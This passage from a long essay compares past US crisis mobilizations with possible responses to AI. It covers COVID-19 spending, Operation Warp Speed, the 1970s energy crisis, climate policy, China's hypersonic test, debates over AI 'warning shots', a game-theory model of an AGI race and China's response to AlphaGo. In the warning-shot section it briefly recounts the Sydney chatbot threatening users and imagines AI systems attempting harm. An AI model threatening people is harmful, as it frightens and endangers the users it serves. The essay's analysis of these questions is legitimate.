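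Repeal is difficult because it takes a new law, which a president can veto. The House first voted to repeal the 2002 Iraq authorization in 2019 and did so again in each of the next three years, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). President Trump, who had cited the authorization as authority for killing an Iranian general, opposed repeal in his first term. Congress repealed it in December 2025, fourteen years after American troops first withdrew from Iraq. A bill to repeal the 2001 authorization has made no progress in the House.

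The Patriot Act's expiry dates worked differently, because supporters of the surveillance powers had to win new votes to keep them. Congress made most of the powers permanent in 2006, but three, including roving wiretaps in intelligence cases, lapsed in 2020. If Congress gave a president emergency powers over AI companies in the days after a shock, an expiry date might therefore restrain their use more than careful wording would.

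## COVID-19: emergency spending without lasting agreement

Within days of September 11, the United States knew whom it was fighting. COVID-19 had no attacker, and the country declared a national emergency about two months after the first reports from China. That delay lets us compare what officials knew in January 2020 with what they did in March. Aschenbrenner, who expects the government to "wake from its slumber" over AI, bases his COVID analogy on those weeks. He argues that hardly anyone could tell in advance where exponential growth would lead, but that once the threat was close enough, the country responded with extraordinary force, even if late and crudely.

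### From the first reports to the CARES Act

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan reported 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) heard about them from his Chinese counterpart on 3 January, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genome a week later. The CDC confirmed the first American case on 20 January. The *Washington Post* later reported that intelligence agencies had raised the virus in more than a dozen of the President's daily briefings in January and February, although the agencies' coordinating office disputed the details.

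On 28 January the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, told President Trump that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency, according to the journalist Bob Woodward. The next day Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, wrote in a memo that more than half a million Americans might die in the worst case. Trump restricted travel from China on 31 January. A week later he told Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu, but in public he kept playing it down.

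American share prices reached a record on 19 February. That weekend Italy sealed off several northern towns, and on 24 February the S&P 500 fell by more than 3%. The White House asked Congress for $2.5 billion the same day. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned that the virus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt daily life. Officials announced the first American death on 29 February, though later tests showed that a Californian had died of the virus on 6 February.

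Most of the national response came in the next four weeks. Italy closed the whole country on 9 March. On 11 March the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, Trump suspended most travel from Europe, and the National Basketball Association suspended its season. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, when the United States had recorded roughly 50 deaths. By 23 March the S&P 500 had lost a third of its value.

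The Senate passed the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act 96 to 0 late on 25 March, when about 1,000 deaths had been recorded. Senators were less united than that vote suggests. Two procedural votes on the bill had failed on 22 and 23 March, and on the night the bill passed, an amendment to stop unemployment benefits from exceeding a worker's old wage failed 48 to 48. The deficit figures below for the first four laws come from *The Budgetary Effects of Laws Enacted in Response to the 2020 Coronavirus* (2020), by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

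| Law | Signed | Senate | House | Added to deficits over about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preparedness and Response Act** | 6 March 2020 | 96–1 | 415–2 | $8 billion |
| **Families First Act** | 18 March 2020 | 90–8 | 363–40 | $192 billion |
| **CARES Act** | 27 March 2020 | 96–0 | Voice vote | $1,721 billion |
| **Paycheck Protection and Health Care Act** | 24 April 2020 | Voice vote | 388–5 | $483 billion |
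| **American Rescue Plan** | 11 March 2021 | 50–49 | 220–211 | About $1,900 billion |

The CARES Act cost about 8% of the previous year's GDP, and the four laws of spring 2020 together cost about 11%. The Eno Center for Transportation's *CBO Says Coronavirus Response Enacted So Far Will Provide $2.8 Trillion* puts the aid in the CARES Act at $2.61 trillion, or 12% of GDP, because it includes $849 billion in loans at face value. The 8% figure includes only the expected losses on those loans. Aschenbrenner's "more than 10%" is therefore right for the four laws together, or for the CARES Act with its loans at face value. The money also went out quickly. The government ran a deficit of $737 billion in April 2020, compared with a surplus of $160 billion a year earlier, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2020*.

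Most of the CARES Act replaced lost income. It gave most adults up to $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and offered small firms loans that would be forgiven if they kept their workers. Governments were asking people to stop working and socializing, and Congress borrowed the money to compensate them, whereas in 1942 the government had asked civilians to give things up so that it could fight a war.

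The agreement on spending lasted less than a year. In May 2020 the House narrowly passed a bill to spend another $3 trillion, which the Senate ignored. The parties did agree on about $900 billion in December, but the following March no Republican in either chamber voted for the American Rescue Plan.

### Data, deaths or markets

Forecasts alone did not persuade the White House. O'Brien and Navarro gave their warnings more than six weeks before the national emergency was declared. Deaths in China had little visible effect either. Italy's outbreak seems to have had more influence, perhaps because Americans could more easily imagine themselves in the crowded hospitals of another rich democracy.

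The size of the relief laws followed the economy more closely. Share prices had fallen by roughly a tenth when Congress approved the first $8 billion. It passed the CARES Act after a much larger crash. The morning after the Senate vote, the government reported more than three million new unemployment claims in one week, nearly five times the previous record. Deaths were rising too, so the order of events can't prove that markets and job losses persuaded Congress to act. But the contents of the act suggest that members were worried mainly about the economy.

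A forecast may have had more influence on the closures. On 16 March, researchers at Imperial College London published a model that projected 2.2 million American deaths if nobody did anything to slow the virus. That day the White House asked people to avoid groups of more than ten. Deborah Birx, its response coordinator, referred to new modelling when she explained the advice. By then Italian doctors were describing what the model predicted, which probably made the forecast easier to believe.

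Individuals changed their behaviour too. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants, hospitals and other public places. Visits were steady until American cases began to multiply in March, then fell 64% by the week of 6 April.

Aschenbrenner is right that the response was fast and large once it began. His condition, that the threat must be close enough, is harder to apply in advance. The virus was already killing Americans in early February, when the federal government was doing little. Closeness also doesn't explain why South Korea, which confirmed its first case on the same day as the United States, had approved a test by 4 February. After an outbreak of a related virus, MERS, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government there changed the law so that it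 could approve tests quickly in an emergency.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the Trump administration started Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort of the health and defence departments to speed up vaccines. In the podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, host Dwarkesh Patel said the operation was the only part of the COVID response that had worked, and that private companies had led it. Aschenbrenner replied that the government had also committed to large advance purchases. He expects an AI project to look much the same, with companies leading it.

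A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more to develop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). Companies normally wait for good trial results before paying for large-scale production, because many candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed paid for factories and doses while trials were still running, accepting that it would lose the money spent on any vaccine that didn't work. Developers also overlapped the phases of their trials.

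Moderna received federal money to develop its vaccine, but Pfizer accepted only an advance order for doses. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses if regulators authorized them. By March 2021 the government had ordered 300 million doses from each company. Patel's point therefore fits Pfizer better than Moderna, although even Pfizer had a guaranteed customer.

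Warp Speed's budget began at about $10 billion and grew to roughly $18 billion by the autumn. Much of the money came from the CARES Act and the other relief laws, so Congress never had to vote on the programme separately. It cost about 1% as much as the CARES Act.

The government made limited use of its power to compel companies. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed*, a review by Congress's audit office, reports that companies were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually arrived within a week. By December, officials had used the Defense Production Act to prioritize 18 supply contracts.

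The Food and Drug Administration authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, seven months after Warp Speed began. The agency used an emergency procedure that requires less evidence than a full licence, and a 2005 law protected the makers from most lawsuits. GAO found that companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, far short of the original goal of 300 million by that month.

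Much of the scientific work predated the programme. Both vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it caused less inflammation. Government and university scientists studying MERS later worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. DARPA, the agency that began as ARPA after Sputnik, had been funding Moderna since 2013. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, two months before Warp Speed began. A similar programme for a disease without that earlier research would probably have taken much longer.

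Warp Speed also didn't need the public's agreement until the vaccines were ready. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who said they would probably or definitely take a vaccine fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, when many feared the government was rushing approval before the election. It rose to 60% in November, but the public later divided along party lines over the vaccination campaign.

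### How early the parties divided

Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, surveyed 3,000 American adults between 20 and 23 March 2020, just before the Senate passed the CARES Act unanimously. They asked 38 questions about behaviour, worries and policy, then compared Democrats with Republicans after adjusting for age, race, income, education, state and several other characteristics.

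Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say they were avoiding contact with others, 12 points more likely to avoid gatherings and 9 points more likely to wash their hands more often. For most behaviours, the gap between the parties was larger than the gap between people earning $50,000 and $150,000 a year. Democrats were also more supportive of cancelling public events and giving workers paid sick leave.

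The parties did not differ on support for firms, which helps explain how Congress could pass the CARES Act while voters were already divided over how to respond to the virus. Gadarian and colleagues caution that their results do not show that party loyalty caused the differences, and that people may have exaggerated or played down their precautions to fit in with their party. The division was also far from complete, as 77% of all respondents were avoiding gatherings, which suggests that most Republicans were too.

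The phone data avoid the problem of self-reporting. Allcott and colleagues compared counties by Trump's share of the 2016 vote, adjusting for local cases, stay-at-home orders, population density, weather and other factors. They found no significant partisan difference in February. In the week of 6 April, counties at the 90th percentile of Trump's vote share had 11.5% more visits than counties at the 10th. By the week of 11 May, the difference was 15.2%.

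In April this gap equalled only 6.5% of the total fall in visits since January, but a month later it equalled 15%. So people in both kinds of county stayed at home in the first weeks, and the disagreement mattered more as they began to go out again.

Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 people in early April to test whether the parties really held different beliefs or were just repeating what their side said. Strong Democrats put the chance of catching the virus within a month, without any distancing, at 60.5% on average, and strong Republicans put it at 49.6%. They also disagreed about how many new cases the country would have in April. The researchers offered half the respondents a chance to win up to $100 for an accurate forecast, but the gap did not shrink, which suggests that the beliefs were sincere.

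More experience of the disease did not bring the parties together. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021 and found that the partisan gap persisted even among people at heightened risk of death. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* analyzed 6,383 adults and found that party predicted support for restrictions more strongly than losing a job or wages did.

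### Stronger rallies elsewhere

Trump's approval in Gallup's polls rose from 44% in early March to 49% later that month. It fell to 43% in early April, recovered to 49%, and then fell to 39% by early June. Leaders in several other democracies gained far more. Approval of the Australian prime minister, Scott Morrison, rose from 41% to 61% within about three weeks in Newspoll, and was still above 60% in early 2021. In Germany, satisfaction with Angela Merkel rose by 11 points in a month to 64%. But approval of Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, fell that spring.

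Americans did rally, but often behind their governors. In a Siena College poll in late March, 87% of New York voters, including most Republicans, approved of how Andrew Cuomo was handling the virus. The difference between Trump and the others fits Richard Brody's view that rallies depend on what other leaders say. Morrison made decisions in a new national cabinet that included state premiers from the opposition party, while Trump argued publicly with Democratic governors and sometimes with his own health officials. Australia also had very few deaths, which probably helped Morrison's rally last.

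### Orders and mandates

By early April more than 40 states had told residents to stay at home. On 17 April, five weeks after declaring the emergency, Trump tweeted calls to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, all states with Democratic governors. In May Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order by 4 to 3.

At the federal level, Trump used the Defense Production Act in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the company was already preparing to do. Biden went further in 2021 with a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested. The Senate voted 52 to 48 to overturn the rule, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it 6 to 3, the same margin as in its ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

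On the four-step scale, the response to COVID-19 went further than the response to September 11. Congress spent far more, and Warp Speed was a crash programme with relaxed rules, though only in one industry. The stay-at-home orders reached the fourth step and restricted more people than any American draft. But the states issued them, most lasted only weeks, and they soon became a partisan issue.

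### The money for the next pandemic

In September 2021, when COVID-19 had killed more than 600,000 Americans, the White House published a plan to spend $65 billion over seven to ten years on preparing for the next pandemic, including faster vaccines, tests and early-warning systems. Officials compared its ambition with Apollo's. The administration wanted the first $15–20 billion included in its social spending and climate bill, but that bill died in the Senate in December. In March 2022 Biden asked for $88 billion over five years, which Congress did not approve. The smaller version of the social spending and climate bill that passed in August had no money for the plan either.

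Congress did create a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, which is step one on the scale. An earlier draft of the same law would have set up an investigation like the 9/11 Commission, but negotiators dropped that provision. In 2023 Congress took back more than $25 billion of unspent COVID money as part of a deal on the federal debt limit. That September it let parts of the main law on pandemic preparedness expire, and in December 2024 it removed their renewal from a spending bill at the last minute.

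The CARES Act had sent money to people and firms that were losing income, and members of Congress heard from them every day. Preparedness money would have helped people in some future year, and few voters were likely to punish a member for leaving it out. Disputes over closures and vaccines had also made Republicans suspicious of the agencies that would have received the money.

After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration left the new White House office largely without staff. In March it moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health departments, although a federal court blocked the cuts in states that sued. Its budget proposal for 2026 would have ended the main federal programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. In August 2025 the health department began to wind down 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million that used mRNA,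 the technology behind Warp Speed's first two vaccines. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization.

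## Why some dangers never produced mobilization

Pearl Harbor, Sputnik, September 11 and COVID-19 all led the government to act. Other dangers looked just as serious to the presidents, scientists or generals who warned about them, but led to much less action. The energy crisis of the 1970s had a foreign adversary and affected almost every household. Climate change has no attacker and no single date, and China's hypersonic missile test of 2021 was a rival's demonstration that harmed nobody. Three cases are too few to estimate how often shocks fail to produce mobilization, but they show which conditions can be present without it.

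### The energy crisis

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States because it was resupplying Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled by January, and drivers queued for petrol. On 7 November President Nixon invoked Apollo and the Manhattan Project as he announced Project Independence, which aimed to make the country able to meet its own energy needs by the end of the decade. Instead, imports rose from about 35% of the oil Americans used in 1973 to 47% in 1977.

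Congress did act quickly when the burden on the public was small or hard to see. In July 1973 the Senate needed the Vice President's vote to shield the planned Alaska pipeline from further lawsuits, but in November it passed the pipeline bill by 80 to 5. Congress also lowered speed limits to 55 miles an hour and put the country on year-round daylight saving time. Support for the clock change fell from 79% in December to 42% in February, once people had experienced the dark mornings. Congress restored standard time for the winter that autumn.

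The government even used compulsion. A November 1973 law required it to set oil prices and tell companies whom to supply. The law was easier to pass than a tax because it kept petrol cheap, which also encouraged people to use more.

In April 1977 President Carter called the effort to save energy the "moral equivalent of war". He and Nixon's other successors asked for measures that would have cost consumers money or taken away some people's right to object, and Congress resisted most of them.

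| Carter's proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| **Higher taxes on crude oil and petrol, 1977** | Dropped after 18 months of argument; a tax on inefficient cars survived |
| **Standby petrol rationing, 1979** | House rejected it 246–159; Congress later allowed a plan for use only in a 20% shortage |
| **Corporation to fund synthetic fuels, 1979** | Approved in 1980 with an initial $20 billion; closed in 1986 after oil prices fell |
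| **Energy Mobilization Board to speed up projects, 1979** | House rejected it 232–131 |
| **Oil import fee of about 10 cents a gallon of petrol, 1980** | Congress blocked it, then overrode Carter's veto 335–34 and 68–10 |

The Energy Mobilization Board would clearly have reached step three on the four-step scale, a crash programme with relaxed rules. Environmentalists opposed it because it might override environmental law, and conservatives because it might override the states. The two groups had little else in common, but together they defeated it. A proposal to suspend permitting rules for AI data centres could face opposition from both groups.

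Many Americans also doubted that the shortage was real. When Gallup asked during the embargo who was to blame, a quarter named the oil companies and only about 7% named the Arab countries, even though those countries had announced the embargo. The public therefore did not necessarily blame a foreign enemy even when there was one. In 1977 there were no queues, so Carter was also asking people to pay for a danger they could not see. But queues returned in 1979 after the revolution in Iran, and Congress still refused the import fee.

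### Climate change after 1988

On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave and a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the warming of recent decades was not natural variation. The testimony made front pages. That month an international conference in Toronto proposed cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to act.

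The Senate approved a United Nations climate treaty in 1992 without recorded opposition, but the treaty set no binding limits. In 1993 the House narrowly passed President Clinton's tax on the energy content of fuels, and the Senate replaced it with a petrol tax of 4.3 cents a gallon. In July 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 to oppose any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries, or that would seriously harm the economy. Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year but never submitted it to the Senate for approval. A bill to cap emissions passed the House by 219 to 212 in 2009 but did not pass the Senate.

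The public divided along party lines as the proposals became more specific. In Gallup's polls, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said in 1997 that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, after more evidence had accumulated, the figures were 76% and 42%.

Congress finally spent heavily in 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act provided about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly through tax credits. No Republican voted for it. Its supporters hoped the people who benefited from the money would defend it, much as Benson Pham hopes would happen with his AI consortium, and most of the new factory investment did go to Republican districts. In July 2025 a Republican Congress nevertheless ended or shortened many of the credits, though it protected some for manufacturing and nuclear power. Benefits to a district may slow a repeal, but three years was evidently too little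 time to prevent one.

### China's hypersonic test

In the summer of 2021 China launched a rocket that carried a glide vehicle around the world before it descended towards a target in China. These vehicles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, which makes them harder to track and intercept than ordinary warheads. The *Financial Times* reported the test in October, and China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. On 27 October General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, said he didn't know whether it was quite a Sputnik moment, but that it was "very close to that".

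The United States responded mainly by spending somewhat more on research. The Pentagon had requested $3.8 billion for hypersonic research for 2022 before the test, and it requested $4.7 billion for 2023, well under 1% of its budget. Congress added about $25 billion to the defence budget in December 2021, but the committees had voted for the increase before the public knew of the test. In 2025, more than three years after the test, President Trump ordered a national missile shield meant to stop hypersonic weapons among others, and Congress put roughly $25 billion towards it with only Republican votes. Trump had wanted a shield for other reasons too.

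Nobody with much influence proposed a crash programme in response to China's 2021 hypersonic test, so Congress never had one to reject. The military case for one was also weak, because China could already reach American cities with ballistic missiles and the United States was developing its own hypersonic weapons. Ordinary Americans could hear Sputnik on a radio, but they had to rely on anonymous officials for news of this test. Although it was a surprise act by an adversary on a specific date, the public barely debated it. The public might respond similarly to a Chinese AI lead that only intelligence agencies could detect.

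### Do people need an enemy?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), argues that people neglect climate change because the human brain evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and sudden. Terrorism has all four features, while global warming has none. His example is that Americans worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which killed hundreds of thousands of people. According to Ethan Zuckerman's notes on one of his talks, Gilbert said that if global warming were trying to kill us, the president would be fighting a war on it "with or without congressional approval".

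Elke Weber, another psychologist, made a related argument about climate in the same year. People learn about risk partly from statistics and partly from experience, and experience produces the worry that leads them to act. Few Americans had been hurt by anything they could confidently attribute to climate change. Weber added that people seem to have a limited capacity for worry, so a new fear can push out an old one.

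Gilbert's essay is an opinion piece, but other researchers have tested its claim about intention. In studies published in 2013, Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske gave people accounts of identical harms and changed only whether somebody had meant to cause them. Participants judged the intended harm to be worse and put a higher dollar figure on the damage, even when the researchers paid them to be accurate. This supports Gilbert on how people perceive harm, but it does not show that they would accept rationing or a draft in response.

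Other evidence counts against the theory as an account of politics. In a survey of about 1,500 Americans that Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in 2012, those who scored highest on scientific knowledge and numeracy were the most divided over climate change, not the most worried. Group loyalty explains that pattern better than a fault in the human brain does. In *We are the villain*, a 2006 letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, Marc Tannenhaus objected that Europeans had higher petrol prices and used more public transport, which he took as a sign that other societies did see warming as a threat. European petrol taxes are much older than concern about the climate, but the general objection is fair, because people with the same brains have adopted different policies.

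The response to ozone depletion is harder to explain with Gilbert's argument. In 1974 two chemists proposed that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. The damage was gradual, invisible and unintended, and the industry resisted regulation for a decade. After scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed within two years to limit the gases, and the Reagan administration supported a strong treaty. By then the United Nations had a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a leading producer, expected to profit from substitutes. Replacing a few gases was also far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels.

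Gilbert's four features therefore seem neither necessary nor sufficient. COVID-19 had no attacker, but Congress still approved enormous emergency spending. The oil embargo was intentional, sudden and immediate, yet it led to a lower speed limit rather than mobilization. The features may well affect how quickly people pay attention, but whether a government then mobilizes depends at least as much on what the response costs and who pays.

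### Who decides that an event is a warning?

Writers on AI risk have used a different experiment to argue that no event will be clear enough. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a 1968 study in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10%. Each person looks at the others to see whether there is an emergency, while trying to appear calm.

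Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Smoke is better evidence of a fire, but people can argue about smoke. He expects every sign of approaching AGI to be open to the same kind of dispute. Even insiders misjudge how close a breakthrough is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years off, but he and his brother flew two years later. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that people who wait for an alarm will, at best, act too late to help much.

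The attack on Pearl Harbor worked as a fire alarm in this sense, because every member of Congress knew that every other member had heard the news. AI has no obvious equivalent, although a president could supply one by declaring an emergency. Politicians also have less reason than in 2017 to fear looking foolish if they say AI alarms them, because in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They still have to agree on a response.

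The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a more basic objection in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people saw an early sign of dangerous AI, and others saw a rather funny bug that was easy to fix. Gwern thinks this will be the usual pattern, because an AI system that tries something harmful and fails will look incompetent. Each harmless failure then reassures people, as near misses in an industry often do before a serious accident.

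This is a good description of how people reacted to Sydney, but near misses don't always reassure the public. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths. It still led to new rules on training and emergency planning, and the government approved no new reactors until 2012. A film about a nuclear accident and a cover-up had opened twelve days earlier, so audiences already had a way to interpret the news. Gwern is right that an event needs an interpretation, and advocates can prepare one in advance.

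Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), use COVID-19 to argue that even an enormous disaster may not lead to an obvious precaution. Some biologists modify viruses in laboratories to make them more dangerous or contagious, and experts had warned about leaks for years. Whether such a leak caused the pandemic remains disputed, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have been enough to ban the riskiest work. Few researchers do this work, and the two think it has produced little benefit. As of August 2025, it continued mostly unrestricted around the world. Stopping AI development would be much harder because so much money depends on it.

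The example is persuasive about bans, although the United States did eventually act. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in some countries and a pause elsewhere, but this came five years late and after the question had become partisan. The same pandemic also produced Operation Warp Speed, so a government that fails to prohibit something after a disaster may still be capable of a crash programme to build something.

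### Shocks that could speed AI up

Most people who write about AI warning shots want them to lead to restraint, and some who favour halting superintelligence have listed the conditions for that. The event has to happen, and early enough to leave time for a response. It must be visceral, sudden and surprising. People have to attribute it to AI and become hostile to further AI development as a result. Advocates must also have a workable policy ready. If any of these conditions is missing, the event could fail to lead to restraint.

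Mobilization needs most of the same conditions, except hostility to AI, which would hinder it. For attribution, blaming China might be enough even if nobody could establish what part AI had played. Several events that would do little to encourage restraint therefore seem more likely to prompt a race. If AI-written software let a few drones defeat a much larger force, the Pentagon would probably want more of it. After a cyberattack on the power grid, companies could argue that only better AI can defend against AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of argument after an AI-assisted biological attack, when companies might say they must rush ahead to build a better defence.

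Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used September 11 to do it. They hope politicians could use a minor AI disaster the same way to ban superintelligence. People with plans for a national AI project could use such a disaster just as well.

### A race in which disaster costs cancel out

A government might also respond to a disaster by racing because its leaders think stopping alone would not make them safer. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first circulated in December 2025, sets out this reasoning in a mathematical model. Two players are racing to deploy AGI. The one who deploys first pays a cost *I* and, with probability *p*, gets a safe system worth *V*. With probability 1 − *p* the system causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the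 expected payoffs are:

- Leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. The catastrophe term appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the condition reduces to *pV* > *I*, whatever the size of the disaster.

Suppose the chance of a safe system is one half, the prize is worth 6, deployment takes 1 from the leader and a catastrophe takes 10 from each side. The leader can expect −3 and the follower −5. Both lose, but leading is better by 2. If the catastrophe takes 100 instead, the leader can expect −48 and the follower −50, so the difference is still 2. Deployment would be worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeded 12 in the first case and 102 in the second. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which players deploy even though they expect a net loss, and this range widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

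The result differs from nuclear deterrence because in this model the other player is about to deploy anyway, so waiting offers no protection. In the Cold War, a country that did not strike first could expect to survive as long as its rival did not strike either.

Fear can even speed up the race. If a player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, leading has an extra benefit equal to *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, multiplied by the difference between the two systems' probabilities of causing one. If that difference is ten percentage points, the benefit is 1 when *D* is 10, and 10 when *D* is 100. Tan concludes that a warning shot won't stop the race, and might accelerate it, unless it leads governments to make developers liable for unsafe systems or to share the prize.

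That conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that both players suffer equally from a catastrophe, that the loser gets almost nothing, and that the race is already under way, so neither player considers that both might stop. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model from the research organization RAND, in which the players choose before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

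Tan also assumes that a warning shot mainly changes beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be. A real accident might change beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is, and that probability does not cancel out. In the example above, if both players came to think a system had only a one-in-ten chance of being safe, the leader could expect −9.4 and the follower −9, so each would rather wait. The extra benefit from thinking oneself safer can also reverse, because after an accident at an American company, the President might reasonably doubt that American systems were the safer ones.

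The model treats each country as a single player, with no Congress or voters, so it explains why a frightened president might want to go faster but not why the public would agree to pay for it.

### When crises did lead to agreement

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) try to explain why some crises have produced rapid agreement. They emphasize how leaders frame the event, whether people accept the authority of those in charge, whether institutions already exist, and whether the main actors' interests align. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries could act at once because they already had the powers and the staff. The major economies were all suffering the same kind of harm, and they later agreed on stricter capital rules for banks.

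The 1986 disaster at the Chernobyl nuclear plant shows the value of an existing institution. Within five months, during the Cold War, governments concluded two binding conventions on nuclear accidents. They did so through the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which the Soviet Union already belonged. But the agency also existed in 2011, when the Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating, and its members adopted only a non-binding action plan. By then the 1986 conventions had filled the most obvious gap, and Fukushima spread much less contamination across borders.

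A national race would need fewer new institutions and laws than the international coordination on AI that Wilkinson and colleagues want to prepare for. The United States already has a Defense Production Act and a Defense Department that buys from AI companies, while international coordination has no comparable agency. Aschenbrenner and others have also published proposals for a national project. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream is better supplied for a race than for restraint, at least for the parts of a race that need little sacrifice.

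The way politicians frame AI can also give people the enemy that Gilbert thinks they need. Wilkinson and colleagues note that British politicians freed up resources during COVID-19 by presenting the virus as a security threat, even though a virus has no intentions. An American president could do this more easily with AI by blaming the Chinese government for an attack. Opponents could instead blame a named company and its chief executive, as much of the public blamed the oil companies in 1973. Blaming China would favour a race, while blaming a company would favour restraint, so after an ambiguous incident politicians would probably first argue about who was at fault.

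## AlphaGo, DeepSeek and the fear of a rival's lead in AI

Since 2016, commentators have compared several AI events with Sputnik. None of these events involved an attack, an accident or any deaths, and everyone knew who the rival was, so they show how far governments will go out of fear of a foreign lead alone. In the earliest case, China was the country that had fallen behind.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

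In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. In May 2017 it beat the world's top player, 19-year-old Ke Jie of China, by three games to none. Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017).

Two months later, on 20 July, China's State Council issued a national AI plan, which DigiChina translated in *Full Translation* (2017). The government aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who had once run Google's business in China, called Ke's match "China's Sputnik moment" and wrote that the defeat set off Beijing's rush to catch up.

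Ke's match came too late to explain much of the plan, since more than a dozen ministries and agencies worked on it. Lee Sedol's earlier defeat is a more likely influence. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* in 2017 that the defeat had made a deep impression on politicians.

But Chinese planning had begun before either match. In March 2015 Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, publicly proposed a state-backed AI project called China Brain, and that July the State Council listed AI among the priorities of its Internet Plus programme. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* notes that the science ministry was put in charge of carrying out the 2017 plan because of its role in earlier AI programmes. AlphaGo probably raised the priority of an existing project, much as Sputnik helped Eisenhower's plans for science teaching.

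The mood in China was not especially fearful either. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* reported that, when AlphaGo played Ke, up to 120 students were turning up for a machine-learning course at Tsinghua University that had 60 places. China's leaders also didn't have to win over an opposition party or face voters, so their response is weak evidence about what Americans would agree to.

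Americans reacted more to the Chinese plan than to AlphaGo. According to The Wire China, Lee became a celebrity in the United States, and before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 it seemed that China might dominate AI. In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In 2021 the commission recommended that non-defence spending on AI research rise to $32 billion a year by 2026, but Congress never came close to providing that much.

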